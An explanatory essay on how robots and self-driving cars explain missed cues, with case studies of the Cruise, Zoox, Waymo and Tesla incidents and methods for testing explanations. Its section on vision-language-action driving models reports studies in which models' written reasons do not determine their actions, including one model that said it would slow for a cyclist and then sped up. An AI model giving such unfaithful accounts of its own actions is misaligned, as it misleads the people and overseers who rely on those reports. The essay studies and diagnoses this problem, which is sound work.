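Explanations with context helped people identify the cause more than those that only named the failed action. Combining context with history worked best overall. People given context were also significantly better at choosing a remedy than people given no explanation, but the researchers report no such advantage over people told only which action failed. Each group had only 13 to 15 people.

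Asking people to choose a remedy also tests their understanding better than asking them to pick the cause from a list. Someone who has just read that the object is hidden from view can pick "hidden" without understanding anything about the robot, but to choose the remedy they have to work out what the robot needs.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. In a second study with 41 people, explanations from their best network helped about as much as the handwritten ones. Across ten trained networks, however, only 82% of the explanations were correct in an office they had not seen in training. When an object was hidden, some explanations gave the wrong cause, such as the object being too far away. A user who believed that would move the object closer and leave the obstruction in front of it. The wrong explanation would read as well as a correct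 one, so clarity ratings would not reveal the error.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues found in *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024) that even a true explanation can create a false belief about what a robot missed. They showed 186 people videos of a real robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. In one version, the screw bin was empty. The robot gave one of three explanations, and viewers then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

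| The robot's explanation | Chose "there were no screws in the bin" | Chose "the robot could not detect the screws that were in the bin" |
|---|---|---|
| It could not complete its task | 24% | 5% |
| It could not pick a screw because it was not able to detect one | 38% | 52% |
| It would not be able to pick a screw, with the condition that had failed | 63% | 27% |

The second explanation was accurate, since the robot had detected no screw. But "not able to detect" usually implies that there was something to detect, and half the viewers concluded that the robot had missed screws that did not exist. Hardly anyone made this mistake when the robot gave no reason. An earlier system by Zhao Han and colleagues had the same limitation, because it could report which action had failed but not why.

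The third explanation came from a robot with *assumption checkers*, small programs that keep testing whether the conditions for a task still hold. This robot reported a problem before trying the action that would have failed. Its explanations also did better than the second explanation when the tray was out of reach (81% of viewers correct, against 39%) and when someone had moved the bin (73% against 57%). The robot's explanations came earlier and gave more information, so LeMasurier and colleagues cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the timing.

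The van example carries the opposite risk. People may take "The van detected no one in the road" to mean that the road was empty, so the explainer has to add that the woman was there.

A picture may help people understand a robot's explanation. In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) filmed a robot that could not turn on a television because it failed to detect a remote control partly covered by a book. The robot explained itself aloud while a screen showed its plan and a camera image with boxes around the objects it had detected. The image showed a box around the book but not around the remote control. In some versions the speech contradicted the image. For instance, the robot said it could not find the television while the image showed a box around the television.

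Agreement between the parts of the explanation affected how correct and sufficient the 74 participants judged it to be. The analysis is preliminary and does not show whether people understood the failure better. A company could show the woman's brother the van's camera image from 25 m, with boxes around the parked cars and none around his sister. Pramanick and colleagues' results still give it a reason to check that the accompanying words match the image.

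People may also fail to notice that anything needs explaining. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the video, they bet $2 on either the robot succeeding next time or a coin flip. The researchers combined the bets with people's confidence in them into a score from −5 to 5. The score fell by 3.40 when the robot fumbled the bottle and by 2.46 when it froze. When it smoothly threw away a reusable flask instead, the score hardly changed, and 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. The overall difference between the failures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, so the ranking is tentative.

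A robot that misses a cue often looks smooth too, because it carries on. Violette and colleagues also found that people's bets on the robot recovered after they watched it succeed. If a fault appears only in low sun, a few successful midday deliveries could restore people's confidence even though the van hasn't improved.

### Wordings for the van

Several short answers to the woman's question "why did you not stop?" are true, or nearly true, but invite a false conclusion.

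| Wording | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "I did not see you." | The van sees as a driver does and was looking elsewhere, so a wave would have helped. |
| "I was on my way to a delivery." | It knew she was there and put the parcel first. |
| "My confidence in the detection was 0.35." | It thought she was probably not there and took the risk. |
| "Had I detected you at 25 m, I would have stopped." | The failure was a one-off, and the van will stop next time. |
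| "My camera was dazzled and I cannot detect people in low sun." | It never detects anyone in low sun, and always does in other conditions. |

Love and colleagues' robot used a wording like the third when it told visitors that it "was not confident in my detection of Person A's skeleton". In the prediction test, visitors given explanations based on detection confidence scored −0.05 on average, and those given explanations based on distance scored 0.37. The groups were small and the difference was not significant, but people plausibly find distance easier to reason about than a detector's confidence.

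The last wording in the table is the best because it gives a cause and warns her about the conditions in which the van may fail again. It still overstates the problem. The van did detect her in low sun, at 8 m. One accident also cannot show that a van always fails in some condition, only that it can. A more accurate answer is:

"You were in the road ahead of me. Low sun dazzled my camera, so I did not detect you until I was 8 m away, which was too close to stop. When the sun is low, I may fail to detect other people in time."

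The first sentence makes clear that the road was not empty. The second gives the cause with "so" and avoids comparing the camera to an eye. The third lets her predict what the van will do on another day. She could not predict that from the cause alone unless she already knew how cameras respond to glare.

The same pattern works for other missed cues:

*[The cue] was [where]. [The cause] kept the robot from detecting it until [time or distance], so the robot [action]. In [conditions], the robot may do this again.*

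If the robot detected the cue but misclassified it, the second sentence has to change, for example to "the van detected you but classified you as a post". If nobody has established the cause, the explainer should say "We do not yet know why". A plausible story about the sun would be more satisfying, but if it is wrong, a listener who believes it will expect the van to be safe whenever the sun is high.

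A counterfactual can follow if the listener has a particular foil in mind. Given the doubts about longer explanations, it is sensible to add one counterfactual at a time and leave the rest for follow-up questions.

A company that warns pedestrians about low sun should also tell them what it is changing, so that they are not left to avoid the van on their own.

### Testing by prediction

Celar and Byrne's first experiment suggests that people who like an explanation may still misunderstand the robot. The ratings of Kaspar's explanations therefore don't establish that people understood the robot. A better test is to give people the explanation, then ask them what the van will do in situations the explanation doesn't mention.

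The situations should be ones where common misunderstandings lead to different predictions. If glare caused the van's failure, these four would be suitable.

| New situation, with a person in the road 25 m ahead | What the van should do | Who is likely to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same street at midday | Stop | People who think it cannot detect pedestrians |
| Low sun ahead, and the person is waving | Brake too late | People who think it was not paying attention |
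| Low sun behind the van | Stop | People who think any low sun is a problem, wherever it shines |
| Low sun ahead, and the van also has a working lidar that can trigger the brakes | Stop | People who think nothing could have detected the woman |

The middle column contains only what the explanation implies. Before using the questions, engineers have to test the van in each situation on a track or in a simulator, because waving might raise the detector's score enough to make the van brake in time. If the van's behaviour does not match the explanation, they need to correct the explanation before testing how well people understand it.

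A full test should have the van fail to stop in about as many situations as it stops. Otherwise people can score well by always trusting it, or always distrusting it, whatever explanation they have read.

Researchers need at least three groups. One reads the explanation, and another reads none, which shows what people would predict without it. A third reads a false but plausible explanation, such as that mud covered the lens. Mud would also hide a person at midday, so this group should do worse on the first question. If it does as well as the others, either people are ignoring what they read or the questions are too easy. Thellman and Ziemke's experiment suggests that each group should have at least a hundred people. Researchers can also collect ratings to see whether people prefer the explanation that helps them predict.

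The answer options should include "I don't know", as in Love and colleagues' test, and people should state their confidence or bet a small sum, as in Violette and colleagues' study. This separates people who know they are unsure from people who are confidently wrong. A pedestrian who does not know whether the van has detected her will probably wait on the pavement, but one who is certain it has noticed her wave may step into the road.

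## When the robot explains itself from the same faulty senses

The delivery van can tell the woman "you were in the road ahead of me" only because it eventually detected her, at 8 m. If it had never detected her, its records would contain no person, and it could report only that it was making a delivery. A robot usually has no sign that it has missed a cue, so an explanation drawn from its own records repeats the error, even when it faithfully describes how the robot decided.

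The error can also spread to the robot's estimate of what other people believe. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) simulated a robot that cooks with a human partner and estimates what the partner knows. In one scene, the person put a plate on a counter outside the robot's view, so the robot's record still showed the person holding it. The robot inferred the person's beliefs from that record, and so assumed that the person also believed they were holding the plate. A robot that works this way cannot find its mistake by comparing its account with what it thinks other people know.

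### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, after removing confidential parts of the Exponent report. Neither firm was disinterested. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on its data. The times below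 come from Exponent.

| Seconds from the car's contact with the woman | What happened | What the car registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | A pedestrian and a car, both correctly tracked |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane | Intermittently a pedestrian, otherwise an unknown object |
| −0.25 | The car began to brake and steer | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | A collision at its side |
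| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | It stopped | A stopping place it could not accept |
| 1.83 | It moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph | A pullover still to complete |
| 3.8 | It was dragging her | A traction control event |
| 5.8 | It began an immediate stop | A mismatch between its wheels |
| 8.8 | It came to rest | |

The car had tracked the woman correctly for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Its predictions put her and the Nissan on conflicting paths, but its planning software did not account for a possible collision between them. To avoid her, the car would have had to request braking by the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have.

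The more important missed cue is her position at impact. Cruise's collision software used the positions of tracked objects just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The lidars that supplied those positions had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. If it had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. The car was designed to respond more mildly to a side collision, by pulling over into the outermost lane.

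The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have completed this manoeuvre by staying where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. Given the design Exponent describes, correcting either error would probably have prevented the dragging, so each passes the but-for test. Neither correction would have prevented the first impact or kept the front wheel from running over her.

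The car lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but that is not why it drove on after hitting her. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, so a steady classification would have changed nothing if her position had still been wrong.

A check designed to catch malfunctions ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a failure in the car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped there, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over.

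### What the car could have said

If someone had asked the car why it moved off again, it would have answered from its records, "I had a collision at my side, so I was pulling over." Asked why it stopped, it could have answered, "One of my wheels was out of step with the others." Both answers would be faithful to its records, but neither would mention that a woman was under the car.

Love and colleagues' search for counterfactuals, run on the same records, could have added that the car would have made an emergency stop if the collision had been at the front. The records don't show that this counterfactual is the important one. But Love and colleagues also advise that a robot state its view of the situation. If the car said "Pulling over after a collision at my side" instead of just "Pulling over", a bystander who had seen the woman in front of the car would recognise the error at once.

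People can repeat the error too. In notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, held to prepare for an NHTSA briefing, the planned answer about why the car had moved was that the company's remote assistance centre had classed the event as a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". This answer gives the label as the reason for the pullover but doesn't explain why the label was wrong.

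### Reasons written by a language model

Some newer driving systems use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images, writes a reason such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and produces a path to drive. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some of these systems compute the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. In those systems the sentence cannot be the reason for the path, though a reader would naturally take it as one.

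Other systems write the reason first and compute the path from it, but this order does not guarantee that the reason affects the path. Let x stand for the images and everything else the model receives, c for the written reason and a for the path. The model draws c from p(c | x), then a from p(a | c, x). Since the second step also uses x, the path can depend on x alone. Evaluations often fail to detect this because they score the text against reference answers and the path against a recorded drive, and a model can do well on both with no link between them.

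Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving. They compared versions of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo from before and after a final stage of training by trial and reward, using 200 scenes. The later version often predicted better paths even where an annotator judged its reasoning equal to or worse than the earlier version's.

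### Editing the reason, then the scene

A direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the path changes with it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model compute a path from the same images. Some edits changed the meaning, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left". Others deleted the text or replaced it with dots. Because a model might react to any new wording, the researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

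effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

They then compared this effect with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether a model that said it would go left or right ended up on that side. These are the results for the three models they ran on one set of 349 real driving events:

| Model | Largest effect of changing the reason's meaning, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Scenes in which the path went the way the model had stated |
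|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The fourth model, ORION, ran on other scenes. Reversing its stated decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did.

AutoVLA's path usually went the way it had stated, yet the meaning of its text had little influence on the path. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, at 26% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The images probably determine both the text and the path, so the two agree without one producing the other.

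Blanking every camera in the Alpamayo test is a drastic change, so 19% may be a fair part of what a small nudge requires. The direction test is crude, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of where it started. Even so, the paths that Alpamayo-1.5 labelled "left" and "right" ended only 1 cm apart at the median, so the stated direction is almost useless for predicting where the car will go.

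Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene. They erased the object that a model had named in its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons never cited the erased object, so the text did respond to the images. However, the path did not always change with the reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path barely changed.

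Written reasoning can change what a robot does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm given a wrong instruction regained 47.8 percentage points of its lost success rate when it received the reasoning it would have written for the right instruction. Researchers therefore have to test whether a stated reason affects the robot's actions for each system and kind of task.

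### Agreement and missed hazards

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving model to be more consistent. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, then produces a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. On held-out scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained only to predict accurate paths. However, the more consistent model's paths were slightly less accurate.

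Consistency checks can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. A model whose path came from its stated reasoning would pass every check, but so could a model that computed the path some other way and wrote an explanation to match.

Their last experiment comes closest to a missed cue. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The best model's reasoning responded appropriately to the hazard in only 18% of cases. Its reasoning and path both did so in 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, but that is a difference of about two scenes, too few to rank the models. None of the models had trained on generated images, so the scores probably understate how they would do with real hazards. Still, the results show that a model can give a fluent reason for its driving that doesn't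 properly account for the most important thing in the scene.

In one of these scenes, the model trained only on paths wrote that it needed to slow down for a cyclist but sped up. Someone who read only the text would conclude that the car had noticed the cyclist and was responding safely.

Asking such a model for a counterfactual does not solve the problem. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on 7,285 questions about real street scenes. Some questions asked whether a car that went through a green light would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of all the questions correctly, and four models did worse than chance. When the models had to plan a path for the altered scene, most either overreacted or barely changed their original path. Models that answered better did not plan better paths, although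 a comparison of so few models could miss a modest relationship. A driving model's answer to "what would you have done?" is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done.

### Models that work only with text

Results for language models that receive and produce only text are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

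gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points available.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

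This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how text models decide. It does not carry over directly to a robot that misses a cue, because the text model received every fact about the patient. If researchers ran the same test on the van's object lists, the van's explanations could score perfectly, and the researchers would still learn nothing about people missing from the lists.

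### What it takes to say "I may have missed something"

A robot can't name a person it has not detected, but it can recognise conditions in which it might miss one. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, describe a construction robot that does this. It slows down or pauses when its confidence in its own view falls below a minimum. In one example, a forklift blocks its line of sight and its confidence falls to 0.52, below the required 0.6. The robot records the situation, the action and the safety limit that applied, so it can answer "why did you slow down?" by saying that it could not see well enough, without knowing what is behind the forklift. The demonstration follows a scripted scenario with no users, and the robot's confidence in its view could be too high.

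Several kinds of evidence could support such an admission, and each has gaps. A *sensor self-check* tests whether a component works. On the morning of the accident, Cruise's car sent a request to recalibrate its right front camera, and technicians completed the work before noon. Yet Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. Self-checks can find a misaligned camera, but a lidar that works but has only a leg in view will pass. The van's dazzled camera would pass too, unless engineers also tested how much of each image the glare had washed out, and a white lorry might set off that test by mistake.

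Disagreement between sensors can reveal what a self-check misses. One of the Cruise car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them. A rule that held the car still while any sensor showed something beneath it might have prevented the dragging. It would also strand cars over plastic bags, and it would fail when no sensor detects the person. The rule needs each sensor's separate readings, so it has to run before the software merges them into one list.

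A detector's confidence could also serve as a warning if it is *calibrated*, which means that 35% of the candidates it scores at 0.35 are people. But a detector can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in the conditions that matter. Suppose it gives a score of 0.35 to 1,000 candidates. Of the 900 it finds in ordinary light, 270 are people, and of the 100 it finds in low sun, 80 are. Overall, 350 of the 1,000 are people, which matches the score, but in low sun the share is 80%. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each kind of light and weather. Calibration also can't help when the detector produces no candidate at all for a person.

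A score also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Kimbrell and colleagues use a method that has a network output an amount of evidence α for each class. The probability of a class is its share of the total, and the uncertainty due to unfamiliar input is

u = C / (α₁ + … + α_C)

where C is the number of classes. Suppose the van's detector has two classes, "person" and "no person". Evidence of 35 and 65 gives a probability of 0.35 for a person and an uncertainty of 0.02. Evidence of 0.7 and 1.3 gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 1, which suggests that the scene is unlike anything in training. The van could respond to high uncertainty by slowing down. In one version of their system, Kimbrell and colleagues use it to decide when to run a further check, such as inferring a red light from the traffic crossing ahead.

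The weakness is that the evidence also comes from a trained network, which may produce strong evidence for an empty road from a washed-out image. The further check will then never run. Low sun may not even count as unfamiliar, because training data can include many sunny streets but few people who are hard to see in them.

Finally, the robot needs to be able to report that it cannot tell, and it needs a set action for that case. Cruise's software was designed to be cautious about an object it could not classify, treating it as a vulnerable road user. The software also classified the place of impact as front, rear, left or right, but the published parts of Exponent's report describe no default for an uncertain location. If uncertainty about the location had triggered an emergency stop, the car might have stayed where it was. But the software may not have registered any uncertainty, and a car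 that makes an emergency stop whenever it is unsure could block traffic or cause a rear-end collision.

The warning "I may have missed something" is also useless, though true, if the van adds it to every explanation. If a language model writes the warning, it needs to be tested like any other stated reason. Engineers can dazzle the camera, then remove the glare, and check whether both the warning and the van's speed change. If the warning appears just as often without glare, pedestrians can't use it to decide when to wait.

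## Judging an account given by a company or an investigator

Most people learn about a robot accident from a company statement, a regulator's filing or a news story, and they cannot rerun the software. They can still work out the account's claims, the evidence for them and who could check them.

It helps to separate the claim "it would have stopped had it perceived her" from the claim "it should have perceived her". Logs and simulations can test the first, but the second compares the robot with a standard, so someone has to say which standard applies. Four American cases in which companies or regulators published accounts in 2026 show how easily readers can mistake an answer to one claim for an answer to the other.

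### A recall with no stated cause

On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless taxi owned by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its taxis in July. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes software that may fail to detect heavy smoke and so let the vehicle enter an area of low visibility. The implied counterfactual is that the taxi would have stayed out if it had detected the smoke, so the variable changed is what the taxi perceived.

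In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox writes that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording also covers a taxi that detected the smoke and drove on, which would be a fault in the decision rule. The taxi entered the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, so it probably detected something, but Zoox does not say whether that was smoke, a fire engine or a person. Zoox writes that it had investigated the root cause, but the form's cause field is blank in the versions it sent to NHTSA on 8 July and 16 July. Zoox was more specific in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), where it described its software losing track of a person close to the vehicle and explained why this was unlikely to happen while the vehicle was moving.

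Zoox also mentions that nobody had closed off the fire scene with cones. Cones might have kept the taxi out, but that is a counterfactual about what the firefighters did, and it can be true without making them responsible for the software.

Zoox says this was the only event of its kind, but does not say whether it searched stored camera images or only its logs. The claim is weaker if it searched only the logs, because they would not show smoke the software had missed.

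The public evidence is a short narrative, without video, logs or test results. Zoox could rerun the drive with its new software, as Uber did after the Tempe collision, and NHTSA could ask for the results. Zoox and NHTSA discussed the root cause for weeks, so NHTSA may know more than it has published.

### A simulated human driver

Waymo's account of a collision in Santa Monica implies that the robot's sensors were not at fault. On 23 January 2026, one of the company's driverless taxis hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo writes that the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

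The counterfactual replaces the taxi's driving system with a simulated person, using a model Waymo does not name, and keeps the approach speed the same. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, compares the claim to Waymo's NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This standard is demanding in one way, because real drivers get distracted. But Koopman objects that such models measure what a driver does once the child is visible, and leave out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time.

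A rough calculation shows how much this omission matters. Under steady braking over a given distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. The taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²), enough to stop a car travelling at up to 15.9 mph. If the taxi had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her.

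The same reasoning gives the simulated driver's delay. If both brake at 7 m/s², the taxi needs about 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 m later, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A driver with that delay who had approached at 13 mph would have hit the girl at about 6 mph, no harder than the taxi did. (These figures rely on Waymo's rounded speeds and assume that the girl stepped out at the same distance from the car.)

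Waymo's comparison is therefore evidence that its taxi reacts faster than an attentive person travelling at the same speed, but it does not show that a careful person would have hit her harder. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) acknowledges that it is often unclear when to "start the clock" on a human response if a situation develops gradually. The taxi has the advantage if the clock starts when the girl appears, but it might not if the clock starts when the queue of cars outside the school comes into view.

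NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms that the taxi braked from 17 mph but gives no impact speed. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The taxi had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so it is hard to treat the school as a hidden cue. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is asking whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution", which a fast reaction does not establish.

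Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before the impact, an explanation of the taxi's decisions and any simulations. The public version of Waymo's reply lists these requests without answers. NHTSA may therefore be able to check the 14 mph figure, but the public cannot.

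A secondhand account can present a question as settled when investigators have left it open. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) says a federal report "concludes" that the taxi did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's preliminary report contains no such conclusion and states that every aspect of the crash remains under investigation.

### A collision that did not happen

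In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo taxi had begun to pull away from a stop sign. The father pushed a stroller between the taxi and his daughter, and the taxi stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes he narrowly prevented a collision. Waymo disputes this, saying that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the taxi had stopped before he moved the stroller into its path.

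The counterfactual here changes the father's action. Waymo claims that the taxi would not have hit the girl even if he had done nothing. The father cannot refute this from what he saw, because he did not wait to find out whether the taxi would stop. He also recalls that the taxi displayed a signal for yielding to pedestrians, which gives Waymo's account some support.

Much of the dispute is about whether the taxi stopped before the stroller moved. If synchronised video and wheel-speed data showed that it did, the stroller could not have caused the stop. Maxwell mentions no published footage or log, so for now Waymo is asking people to take its word. Bystanders and the taxi's passenger might remember which happened first, but Waymo has the data that could establish it.

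Even with that data, "detected the pedestrians" might mean that the software had detected the father standing in the road but missed the small child lying near him. To check, an engineer could remove the father and the stroller from the recorded scene and test whether the taxi still stops, and stays stopped, for the girl alone.

### Tesla's software update

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's investigation of FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust concerns the part of the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to this part "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

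This claim is much weaker than saying that the update would have prevented three crashes. The update changes whether the software detects that its view is poor. To prevent a crash, the software would also have had to warn the driver early enough, and the driver would have had to notice and respond. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any alert came immediately before the impact, so an alert half a second earlier could "affect" a crash without preventing it. The wording also raises a question about the other six crashes.

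Another change would affect the camera readings. Tesla has said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In July NHTSA asked the company to assess, crash by crash, whether this would have improved object detection and the system's response, or to explain why it could not say. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed a warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. This matters to Tesla's counterfactual because a warning can help only if the driver notices it.

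NHTSA is in a good position to check Tesla's answers because it asked for videos, logs and test results, and a company that fails to respond properly can face penalties of up to about $139 million. Tesla's replies were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. Outsiders will see less, since companies can request confidential treatment and file a redacted public version. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with federal crash records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and readers who know that a system was engaged still don't know what it perceived.

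The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Who answers for "should have perceived"

Zoox's recall is clearer on this question than on the other one. By reporting the failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke as a safety defect, the company accepted that its taxis should cope with such smoke. Waymo's Santa Monica statement, by contrast, describes in detail what the taxi did after detecting the girl, but does not say how cautiously it should have driven before it could see her.

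The *maker* is responsible for what the system can detect, for the limits it knew about or should have tested for, and for what the system does when its view is poor. The *operator* is responsible for where, when and how fast the robot travels. Zoox first responded to the fire as an operator, by strengthening its measures to keep taxis away from active fires before the new software was ready. Zoox and Waymo both develop their driving systems and run the taxis, so neither can pass responsibility to a separate operator.

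With Tesla, the customer is the driver, and the company can argue that the driver should have seen what the cameras missed. The strength of that argument depends on what Tesla led drivers to expect. NHTSA listed 15 public claims and asked whether each was accurate. One was Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A company that tells drivers this has a weaker case for expecting them to take over in low sun.

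The *regulator* is responsible for setting the standard and enforcing it. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to finish broader competency standards for driverless vehicles before President Trump's current term ends. Until then, much of the argument over what a vehicle should perceive will happen after something has gone wrong. Shortly before the Zoox recall, the head of the agency had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A regulator that has identified a pattern is responsible for what it does next, but the company remains responsible too. Courts may divide legal liability differently.

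### Questioning the decision rule with logic

An investigator who obtains the software can test it more thoroughly than by rerunning one accident. In "Put the Car on the Stand" (2023), Samuel Judson and colleagues compare this testing to cross-examining a witness. Their tool, soid, works in four steps, which the van's braking rule can illustrate.

1. **Turn the program into a formula.** A technique called *symbolic execution* runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and records which conditions lead to which output. If c is the confidence that a person is in the van's path, the formula is: brake if c ≥ 0.6, otherwise drive on.
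2. **Check the facts.** The investigator enters the logged value, c = 0.35, and asks whether the formula gives "drive on". If it doesn't, the log or the program is not the one from the accident.
3. **Ask a counterfactual question.** A "would" question covers every case in a range, for example whether the van would brake for every c from 0.6 to 1. A program called an *SMT solver* searches for a counterexample, meaning a value in that range for which the van drives on. If none exists, the answer is proved for the whole range. A "might" question asks whether at least one case exists, for example whether any c below 0.6 makes the van slow down.
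4. **Use the answer to choose the next question.** The solver finds no c below 0.6 that slows the van, so the investigator may go on to ask whether any input about glare does.

The solver can find exceptions nobody thought to test, which simulation can miss. Suppose a programmer had made the van ignore new detections for one second after a false alarm. A hundred reruns of the accident might never trigger this exception, but a "would" question that covered recent false alarms would expose it. A similar question for Zoox's software, whether the taxi stays out whenever its percept contains heavy smoke, could separate "detect" from "respond".

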